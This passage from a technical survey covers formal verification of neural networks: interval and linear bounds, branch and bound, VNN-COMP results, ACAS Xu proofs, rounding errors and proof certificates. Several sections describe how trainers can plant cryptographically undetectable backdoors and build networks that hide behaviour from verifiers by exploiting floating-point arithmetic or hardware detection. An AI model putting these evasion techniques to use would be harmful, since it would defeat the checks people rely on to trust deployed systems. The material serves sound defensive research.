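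These results also limit what verifiers can certify. Suppose an honest training method produces perfectly robust networks, and a trainer can undetectably backdoor them so that every input has a counterexample nearby. A sound verifier cannot certify the backdoored networks. If it were efficient and often certified the honest ones, it would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore almost always fail to certify the honest networks, even though they are robust.

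*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a weakness in the 2022 result for cosine networks. Someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs at least as effective as the trainer's, so the backdoor gives the trainer no special power. The paper's theorem covers deep networks whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Under these conditions, the honest and backdoored networks are so similar statistically that even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart.

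With the key, the trainer can change any input substantially with little effect on the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. A face recogniser with this flaw, for example, might treat two different images as the same person. The bank's failure is different because a small change reverses the decision.

An attacker who can only supply mislabelled training examples has less power. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the rule that triggers such a backdoor. The defender does this by repeating the attacker's training procedure on as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that trigger the backdoor. The theorem doesn't provide a way to obtain those examples or to detect that a backdoor exists.

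Smoothing gives only partial protection against a malicious trainer. Its theorem holds for any f, including a backdoored one, and smoothing can neutralise a backdoor triggered by a change to the input that is much smaller than the noise. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The trainer could also corrupt f's answers for a chosen input and all the inputs around it, and g would then return a wrong answer with a valid certificate of stability.

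A customer who needs only computing power could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the training instructions. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also protects a customer much less if they rely on the supplier's expertise to choose the training method.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether the model has one. The defender queries the model at random points instead of near the input in question, and combines the answers.

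Suppose the correct output is 2x + 1, and the trainer has corrupted the model's output at x = 10. The model outputs 7 at x = 3 and 13 at x = 6, and the straight line through these two points gives the correct answer, 21, at x = 10. The defender repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, in case some pairs include corrupted points. Corrupting everything near x = 10 doesn't help the trainer much, because most queries are elsewhere.

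The theorems have three conditions:

- The model must be accurate on average. The defender can check this on a random sample, so there is no need to trust the supplier.
- The defender must know how ordinary inputs are distributed. The main theorems assume a uniform distribution.
- The true relationship between inputs and answers must be close to one of a few simple kinds. It may be linear, a polynomial, or "Fourier-heavy", which means that a small number of simple patterns in yes-or-no inputs determine the answer. Shallow decision trees are an example of this last kind.

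For Fourier-heavy relationships, the defender gets a new model that is statistically almost the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. For linear and polynomial relationships, the defender corrects one answer at a time. The basic linear method needs no new labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features. However, it magnifies ordinary errors. With 100 features, getting every answer to within one unit requires a model that is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs.

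The third condition is the hardest to meet. A defender may have good reason to believe that a price or a physical quantity depends almost linearly on a few measurements, but nobody has such a description of how pixels determine whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. These theorems therefore do not protect someone who buys a pedestrian detector from an untrusted supplier.

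## Proving a property of a neural network

An adversarial search runs a network on only some of the possible inputs, whereas a verifier uses the network's weights to calculate what the network could output across a whole region of inputs. This is possible because each layer does simple arithmetic. It calculates weighted sums and applies a fixed function to each one, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

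### One network, three bounds

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show the method:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5. There are infinitely many inputs, so no number of test runs can prove that it holds for all of them.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 2. The second unit has the same range, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct, but y never reaches it because both units would have to output 2. The first does so only when x₂ = 1, and the second only when x₂ = −1. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic does not account for the two units sharing their inputs.

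A linear relaxation keeps that connection by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1, which touches it at both ends of the range. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2

Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 3. The remaining error comes from the line, which is 1 too high at z = 0.

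Splitting removes that error. A ReLU unit is either active, and outputs its input unchanged, or inactive, and outputs zero. In each case it is exactly linear. Two units give four cases:

- Both are active: y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- Only the first is active: y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- Only the second is active: y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- Neither is active: y = 0.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y never exceeds 2, and it equals 2 whenever x₁ = 1. Only splitting proves that y is at most 2.5. The other two methods give bounds of 4 and 3, which are sound but too loose to show whether y can exceed 2.5.

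### Combining the methods

Engineers call the first two methods bound propagation because they carry bounds from layer to layer. Bound propagation is fast, since it uses much the same arithmetic as running the network, but the errors build up in a deep network.

Verifiers can reduce the errors by choosing the lines well. In the example, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. With a slope of 0 for both units, the verifier computes a lower bound of 0 for y, which is exact. With a slope of 1, the lower bound is 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically to get the tightest bound it can.

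Branch and bound splits units only where the bounds are too loose. In the example, the relaxed bound of 3 is too loose to prove the property, so the verifier splits the first unit. If that unit is inactive, y is the output of the second unit alone, which is at most 2, and this branch is finished. If it is active, the relaxed bound is still 3, so the verifier splits the second unit as well and gets a bound of 2 in both cases. The proof takes three cases instead of four. In larger networks, branch and bound can avoid vastly more cases, because the bounds often show that a unit is active throughout the region, or inactive throughout it, and therefore never needs splitting.

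A verifier can also divide the input space into pieces. If it cuts the range of x₁ at 0 and at 0.5, the relaxed bounds in the three pieces are about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4, which proves the property without splitting any unit. This works well for a network with a few inputs, but an image has too many pixels for this method.

Exact encodings leave the search to a general-purpose solver. For a unit with input z between −2 and 2 and output r, the engineer adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

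r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ 2δ, r ≤ z + 2(1 − δ)

These constraints force r to equal z if δ is 1 and to equal zero if δ is 0. The engineer then has the solver search for an input that makes y greater than 2.5. The solver either finds one, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists. If δ is allowed to take fractional values, the solver no longer has to search through cases, but the best upper bound it can prove on y goes back up to 3.

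Solvers can also record combinations of active and inactive units that turn out to be impossible, so that they never explore them again. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse these records from one proof to the next. To find how much disturbance a network tolerates, an engineer attempts a series of proofs over regions of different sizes, and a combination that is impossible in one region is also impossible in any smaller region inside it. Reusing the records made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

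Another family of verifiers calculates the set of possible outputs instead of a bound on one number. NNV, developed at Vanderbilt University, represents a region as a centre point plus multiples of fixed directions, with linear constraints on the multiples. In the example, the centre is zero and the multiples are x₁ and x₂ themselves, so the first layer preserves the relationship between the two sums exactly. Each ReLU can then split the set in two, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs whose input sign the bounds can't determine. For networks too large for this method, *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds a mode that samples inputs and uses conformal prediction, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

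### The worst case

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. If a property is false, you can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But no known algorithm can always find a counterexample, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The proof of hardness represents a logic puzzle as a ReLU network. Suppose the inputs A, B and C should each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and one clause of the puzzle is "A or not B or C". Then ReLU(B − A − C) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out values in between, the network can also calculate A − ReLU(2A − 1), which is zero only when A is 0 or 1. A verifier that can determine whether all these quantities can be zero together can therefore solve the puzzle, and solving puzzles of this kind is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

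VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, includes 100 networks built in this way, with up to 100 logical variables each. In 2025, three of the seven verifiers solved all 100, so not every such problem is as slow as the worst case. Another VNN-COMP benchmark, ReLUSplitter, rewrites networks so that they calculate the same function with more units that need splitting. The best verifier solved 78% of these problems. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how the network represents the function as well as on the function itself.

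### Proofs about ACAS Xu

Much of this technique grew out of work on the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Its table scores each of five advisories in each state of an encounter, and the system chooses the advisory with the best score. Forty-five networks approximate this large table, each covering one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

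Engineers can read a table entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for the states between the entries. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver for checking what these networks do across whole regions of such states. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex lets some ReLU units temporarily have outputs that don't match their inputs, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases, active and inactive, only when repairs keep failing. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. Earlier verifiers had handled networks about a tenth of that size.

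Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. One forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original proofs took from a few seconds to several days, and some never finished. Reluplex also found violations. One property applies when the other aircraft is far above or below and the last advisory was a weak left turn. The network should then advise "clear of conflict" or another weak left, but Reluplex found a state in which it advised something else.

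The competition still uses these properties. It checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems, each with a 116-second limit. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 186. One of them, nnenum, solved several in less than two seconds on a machine without a graphics processor, including about one second of start-up time.

The verifiers proved 139 of the 186 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Some violations would not endanger an aircraft, because one property, for example, only forbids the network from ranking "clear of conflict" last when a distant aircraft is much slower. Proving all ten properties would not show that a network gives good advice, because each covers only part of the possible states.

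### From one decision to a whole encounter

None of the ten properties says that the aircraft will stay apart. That depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move in between. A closed-loop proof includes that motion:

1. Start with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds for both aircraft.
2. Use a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in that set.
3. For each advisory, calculate the set of states the aircraft could reach by the time of the next one.
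4. Repeat until the aircraft have passed each other, and check that none of the sets includes a collision.

Small overestimates can ruin such a proof, because each step starts from the overestimate of the last. Suppose a vehicle is x metres from a line, with x between −1 and 1, and at each step its controller moves it by −x/2. The distance halves each time, so after ten steps the vehicle is within a millimetre of the line. Interval arithmetic treats the position and the correction as unrelated, so its bound on the distance grows to 1.5 metres (1 + 0.5) after one step and about 58 metres after ten.

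Bak and Tran analyzed ACAS Xu by working backwards from collisions. They rounded the states to a grid, so that every state in a cell received the same advisory, and calculated which cells could lead to a collision. When they couldn't prove the rounded system safe, they made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks also let the aircraft collide. Working backwards suits this problem because collisions make up a small part of the possible states.

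Engineers can sometimes avoid following every step by finding a set of safe states that the system never leaves. In the example, every vehicle within 1 metre of the line is within half a metre one step later. A proof about one step therefore shows that a vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the line stays within 1 metre forever. For more complicated systems, engineers train a second network to describe such a set. A verifier then has to show that every state in the set is safe and leads to a state in the set.

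The 2025 competition included 12 problems of this kind, taken from standard control tasks. Unlike most robustness proofs, these problems covered every state within the stated limits, not just states near one example. α,β-CROWN proved 6 and found counterexamples to the other 6. In another benchmark, a quantity must decrease as a flying drone approaches its target. The same verifier proved 68 of the 80 problems and found counterexamples to the other 12. These systems have only two to six state variables. The drone benchmark also uses a small trained network to model the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

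A camera makes a closed-loop proof much harder, because the verifier needs a model of which images go with which positions. One of the benchmarks provides this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway, much as TaxiNet does. A trained generator network produces camera images from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent differences in the surroundings. Its output feeds into the steering network, so the verifier analyzes one combined network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

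The task was to show that, in each of 60 small regions, the combined network stays close to a simple linear formula. Engineers can then analyse the aircraft's motion using the formulas and a margin for error. Six of the seven verifiers solved all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. The result covers only images that the generator can produce, as with the rendered scenes in Seshia and colleagues' proposal.

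### What the competition shows

The organisers of VNN-COMP run every verifier themselves on rented machines of equal cost, which matters because several organisers enter their own tools. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it stops without an answer or runs out of time. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100.

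The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. The ranking on the regular benchmarks, with each score as a share of the possible 1,600 points, was:

| Place | Verifier | Share of possible points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 98% |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 89% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 77% |
| 4 | CORA | 62% |
| 5 | NNV | 50% |
| 6 | nnenum | 46% |
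| 7 | SobolBox | 37% |

The organisers also scored the results under a slightly more lenient rule for accepting counterexamples, and NNV and nnenum then changed places.

α,β-CROWN solved every problem in 12 of the regular benchmarks and 4 of the extended ones. The next table gives its results on the other nine benchmarks and, for comparison, on ACAS Xu and VGGNet16.

| Benchmark | Subject | Proved | Violated | Share solved |
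|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | photographs | 17 | 1 | 100% |
| MetaRoom | indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 94 | 5 | 99.0% |
| Traffic signs | road signs | 0 | 43 | 95.6% |
| ml4acopf | electricity grid | 58 | 5 | 91.3% |
| TinyImageNet | small photographs | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| CORA | digits and small pictures | 22 | 131 | 85.0% |
| YOLO | object detection | 61 | 0 | 84.7% |
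| ReLUSplitter | rewritten networks | 151 | 20 | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | small pictures | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| ViT | small pictures, with a transformer | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |

A problem counts as solved if a tool finds either a proof or a counterexample, so a high share solved doesn't mean that the networks are safe. All 43 solved traffic-sign problems and most of the solved CORA problems ended in counterexamples. A low share can also mislead, because it depends on which problems were chosen and how long the tools had. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks, left out problems that a simple method could prove, and the time limit was 100 seconds.

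The largest network was VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters and takes photographs represented by 150,528 numbers each. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for this network, but some allowed only one pixel to change. The ViT networks are simplified versions of the transformer design that language models use. They have at most 76,000 parameters, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. The difficulty of a problem can depend more on the size of the input region and the kinds of calculation in the network than on the number of parameters.

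The safeNLP benchmark covers text classification, such as detecting when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The proofs cover only the small network. α,β-CROWN proved the required property in 433 of the 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in the other 647. Proofs of this kind are far from covering a language model that translates whole programs.

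In 2026, the competition grew to 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks with 3,618 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 verifiers. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck was a new entrant that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the Claude Opus 4.8 model. SuperSimple, which came ninth, runs an adversarial search, then tries bound propagation, and stops without an answer if neither settles the question.

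The organisers also introduced a format for specifications that can refer to several networks, or to the same network twice. Engineers can use it to state requirements, such as the one for the loan network, that relate two outputs, without merging copies of the network by hand. Two of the new ACAS Xu benchmarks use this format.

A 2026 benchmark proposed by Konstantin Kaulen consists of problems that the verifier α,β-CROWN could not solve within the time limit in a much larger test. Kaulen trained six image classifiers specifically to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It reached no answer in 5% of the 60,000 attempts.

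One of the six networks classified 85.4% of small pictures correctly. The verifier proved that 60.3% of the pictures would keep their correct label even if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. It ran out of time on another 14.3%, so the true share is between 60% and 75%. A narrower network classified only 83.5% correctly, but the verifier proved the same property for 66.0% of the pictures. An engineer who needs a proof may therefore prefer the less accurate network.

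### Steering in fog and darkness

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied bound propagation to networks that steer a car directly from a camera image. They used a driving simulator with two roads, a highway and a city arterial. For each road, they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units. The networks only steered, and a conventional controller kept the car at 20 miles per hour.

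The set of inputs is unusually concrete. At fixed points along the route, 133 of them on the arterial, the simulator produced two images from exactly the same camera position, one clear and one in fog. The set contains every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The strength s can differ at each point. Night and low sun have their own sets, built in the same way. None of the sets includes rain, mixtures of fog and darkness, or views from any other camera position. Blending the pixels of a clear image and a night image doesn't necessarily produce the image a camera would record at dusk.

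The verifier cut the range of s at each point into 16 pieces and calculated how far the blend could move the steering from its value in the clear image. It then averaged these changes along the route, on the reasoning that brief errors in opposite directions cancel out. To find an acceptable average, Ghalan and colleagues calculated how far a steady error would push the car sideways. If the steering is off by an angle Δ for T seconds, the car drifts by about

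v²T²Δ/(2L)

where v is its speed and L the distance between its axles. The car had 0.668 metres to spare on each side. With T set to 1.85 seconds, a value they fitted to test drives on the highway, a steady error of about 0.84 degrees would use up that margin.

On the highway, the verifier's results matched the test drives in every case. The network trained only in clear conditions passed for fog but failed for night and low sun, and the other network passed for all three. On the arterial, the verifier rejected the clear-trained network for all three conditions, and the car left its lane in each on its test drives. It also rejected the other network for fog and night, although that network had completed its test drives. Ghalan and colleagues found strengths of these conditions, varying from point to point along the road, that pushed the average error about 20% over the limit, so loose bounds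 didn't cause the rejections. No weather in the simulator varies that way, however, so the rejections don't show that the car would ever leave its lane.

Ghalan and colleagues point out that testing ten strengths at each of 133 points would mean testing 10¹³³ combinations. A tester could find the worst of these by running the network 1,330 times and adding up the worst result from each point, because the steering change at one point doesn't depend on the strength at any other and the criterion is an average. Unlike this test, the proof also covers all the strengths between those ten.

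The bigger doubt concerns the criterion, since a network could meet it at every strength of fog or low sun and still steer the car out of its lane. In full fog on the arterial, the average steering error of the clear-trained network was only 69% of the limit, yet the car left its lane on every lap. In low sun the error was 37% of the limit, and the car again left its lane on every lap. The verifier rejected the network in these conditions because intermediate strengths pushed the error over the limit, and Ghalan and colleagues take this as evidence that the proof found failures between the test cases. But the car had also failed at full strength, where the network met the criterion.

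One reason may be that the proof uses images from fixed positions along the route. Once a steering error moves the car sideways, its camera records the road from outside those positions, and the bound no longer applies to the network's next output.

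## What a proof about a network leaves uncovered

Most verifiers treat a neural network as a formula over exact real numbers. Computers round almost every result, so the installed network calculates something slightly different. The verifier may also contain bugs, and engineers often compress or retrain a network after the proof. For any of these reasons, a proof that looks correct may not apply to the component in use.

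### Rounding and the order of addition

Many networks use 32-bit floating point, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, which divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, its output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A proof that relied on SoftSign never decreasing would not hold for the 32-bit program.

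Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. The 32-bit format can't represent 16,777,217, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 comes to 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 comes to 1. A graphics processor divides long sums among many units that work in parallel, and the order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of images it processes together.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed early on that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They looked for inputs whose distance from the nearest change of label was almost exactly the certified distance, where a tiny error can change the verifier's answer. A verifier that certifies only inputs with some margin to spare is not necessarily immune to rounding errors.

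Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested such a verifier, which was itself formally verified and calculated with exact fractions. On three normally trained image classifiers, he found false certificates only for changes to the image with a Euclidean distance of at most about two millionths. At the distances researchers normally use for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, his search found none for any test image. Rounding is therefore a small risk at ordinary distances for a network that nobody has tampered with, although the verifier does not prove this.

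Tampering with a network can lead a verifier to issue false certificates. Murray altered the networks so that large values cancelled out in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors on a real computer. The altered digit classifier was still 98.3% accurate, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a classifier of small colour pictures, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

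Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the computer they run on. Each classified 98% of handwritten digits correctly in its normal mode and 0.1% when its hidden behaviour was active. One of them failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time but worked normally when it received them in batches of ten. The researchers ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on these networks. All ten missed a hidden behaviour that depended on numerical precision and the hardest of those that depended on the order of additions. This last behaviour did not appear in any of the eight set-ups the researchers tried, but some permissible order of additions would trigger it.

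These constructions are mainly a concern for customers who buy the network from an untrusted supplier rather than train it in-house. Those customers can't rely on a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic, no matter how good the verifier is.

### Proofs for the arithmetic in use

One remedy is to prove the property for a fixed computing environment. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic gives correct bounds if it follows the same order of additions, precision and rounding rules as the installed network. The proof then covers only that environment. Some software libraries always add in the same order, but *TAO* (2025) notes that they run slower and take engineering effort. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for the order that gives the most extreme result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding that order is NP-hard in general.

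Murray instead calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs. His method starts from the margin, the gap between the scores of the winning class and a rival. If the margin can change by at most L for each unit of distance, no change of size ε can reverse the decision in exact arithmetic as long as

margin > Lε

He keeps this condition and adds the largest possible rounding errors at the original image (E₁) and at any image within ε of it (E₂):

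margin > Lε + E₁ + E₂

Suppose the margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3. The first condition holds, because Lε is 1.5. If rounding could shift the margin by up to 0.3 at each image, the second condition would require a margin above 2.1, so the method would not issue the certificate.

On four of five image classifiers, the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified fell by less than three percentage points under the stricter condition. On the fifth, which classifies small colour pictures, the share fell from 36% to 17%. Murray raised it to 27.5% by measuring the rounding errors with a more precise run of the network. The check takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop. On the same network, the share for ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, fell from 41% to 3%, even though Murray had it count only part of the rounding error.

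Neither Murray's method nor ERAN certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a serious limitation because specialised hardware for neural networks often uses 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. Murray's method also assumes that every operation rounds in the standard way, but some fast hardware routines don't. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python.

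A third approach treats the network as a C program and applies software verifiers, which already model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, allowing 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The researchers help develop one of the eight tools, so they had no obvious reason to make the results look bad.

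### When the verifier is wrong

The VNN-COMP results also show how often specialised verifiers make mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues counted wrong results in 2025 under two rules. Under the strict rule, a counterexample was valid only if it violated the specification on the organisers' computer. Under the lenient rule, counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth were also valid, because some inputs violated a specification on one machine and satisfied it on another.

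| Verifier | Wrong results, strict rule | Wrong results, lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

These counts include cases in which a tool reported a violation but supplied no valid counterexample. The additional errors under the lenient rule are all claimed proofs, since each tool's number of accepted proofs fell by as much as its number of errors rose. Some of those proofs may well be correct, because the rule would count a property that holds by less than a millionth as violated.

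The figures can also be too low, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks avoid this problem. For example, the α,β-CROWN team contributed networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, so any tool that claims a proof for one of them almost certainly has a bug.

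Testing a verifier this way is useful, but it has the same limits as other testing. Proving the verifier correct is impractical, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, because verifiers are complex programs built for speed. Instead, the verifier can record the steps behind its result in a certificate that a much simpler program, the proof checker, can examine.

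Take the earlier example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the claim that y never exceeds 2.5. Call the outputs of the two units r₁ and r₂. When both units are active, three equations hold:

y − r₁ − r₂ = 0

r₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0

r₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0

Adding them gives y − 2x₁ = 0. If y exceeded 2.5, then y − 2x₁ would be more than 0.5, because x₁ is at most 1. This contradicts the equation, so y can't exceed 2.5 in this case. The certificate for the case is the list of multipliers for the equations, here 1, 1 and 1. Finding them may take the verifier a lot of computation, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare. The checker also confirms that the verifier considered both the active and the inactive case for every unit it split.

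*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such certificates to Marabou, a successor of Reluplex, and tested them on the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou proved 113 properties, and the checker accepted every step for 97 of them. Across all 113, the checker rejected 77 of 1.46 million cases. A slower, more exact solver then proved each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's conclusions in those cases were correct despite the faulty certificates.

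Writing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than finding the proofs. The real overhead may be higher, because the researchers had to turn off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. Certificates can also become very large, because their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks them by removing recorded intermediate results that the proof doesn't need. No method is likely to keep every certificate short, because that would mean NP equals coNP, which most researchers in complexity theory think unlikely.

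The checker must be trustworthy too. Marabou's own checker used floating-point arithmetic, so researchers wrote another in Imandra, a language that let them prove it sound. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) instead wrote certificates in a standard format that an existing independent checker reads using exact arithmetic. Over 99% of the certificates passed. PICID gave one wrong verdict, and the certificate for that verdict showed which steps could have caused the error.

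PICID handles only ReLU networks. Its certificates don't cover preprocessing, in which the verifier turns the network and the property into equations, so an error there would produce a valid proof about the wrong equations. The equations use exact numbers, so even a perfect certificate doesn't cover rounding in the installed network. The strongest verifiers in the competition don't have to provide certificates yet, although the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

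### Changing the network after the proof

A proof covers one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, even if only to fix a single mistake, and so does compressing the network to run on a small device. Quantisation, a common kind of compression, rounds each weight to one of a fixed number of levels. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, so rounding moves a weight by at most half the gap between levels, or about 0.2% of the range of weights.

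Tumlin and colleagues use that limit to cover the compressed network before anyone builds it. Their verifier lets each weight in a layer vary by up to 0.2% of the range and checks whether any combination could change the classification. For one layer of a digit classifier, it proved that no combination could do so for 69 of 100 test images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The bounds were too loose to settle the other 31. The researchers varied one layer at a time, but real compression usually changes them all. The calculation becomes much slower when several layers vary, and it assumes that the compressed network still uses exact arithmetic.

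Engineers can also bound the difference between the old and new networks. If they have proved that the original output never exceeds 2 and that compression changes it by at most 0.3, the compressed network's output never exceeds 2.3 and so stays within a limit of 2.5. Murray describes several tools that calculate such differences for compressed networks and for networks with some connections removed, again in exact arithmetic.

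Compressing a network by quantising it to whole numbers can also help with rounding, because adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, provided no sum is too large for the format. Jia and Rinard recommended quantised networks for this reason. An engineer who plans to use one should verify the quantised version, including its exact rounding rules, and install it unchanged.

Converting a network to another format can change its behavior without changing any weights. ONNX, the format that the competition uses, doesn't specify the order of operations. Manino and colleagues converted competition problems to C and reran the known counterexamples for 208 properties. For two properties, none of the counterexamples still worked. They removed those two problems, but had no comparable way to recheck the properties that verifiers had proved.

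Anyone judging a certificate should ask which weight file, program and hardware it describes. A cryptographic hash of the weight file can show whether the installed weights are the ones the verifier analysed, but not whether the hardware performs the same additions in the same order.

### Proofs about transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention layers combine information from different words by taking weighted averages. The weights depend on the input, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If two words both have the value 3, their weighted average is always 3. But interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so both could be 0 or both could be 1, and it gives a range of 0 to 6. Verifiers need special methods to keep track of relationships such as the weights adding up to 1.

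In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues presented such methods in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* and proved that small text classifiers would keep their answer when an attacker replaced words with synonyms. In the 2025 competition, even the best verifier left many problems on vision transformers unsolved. An 8-billion-parameter language model, which is small by current standards, is about 100,000 times larger than those transformers.

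A network's size doesn't always prevent a proof. Murray reports that the margin check in exact arithmetic now works for models with a billion parameters. The check needs only a limit on how fast the outputs can change with the input, so it doesn't track individual units. But it still proves only local robustness.

Another line of research starts from an understanding of how the network works internally. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained tiny transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

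The networks pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output, and a proof can use this. For each possible largest number, the proof bounds how much attention the smaller numbers could take and how much they could then change the output. The number of cases grows only with the cube of the number of possible values, and 64³ is about 262,000. The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy over all inputs, and therefore a maximum failure rate when every input is equally likely.

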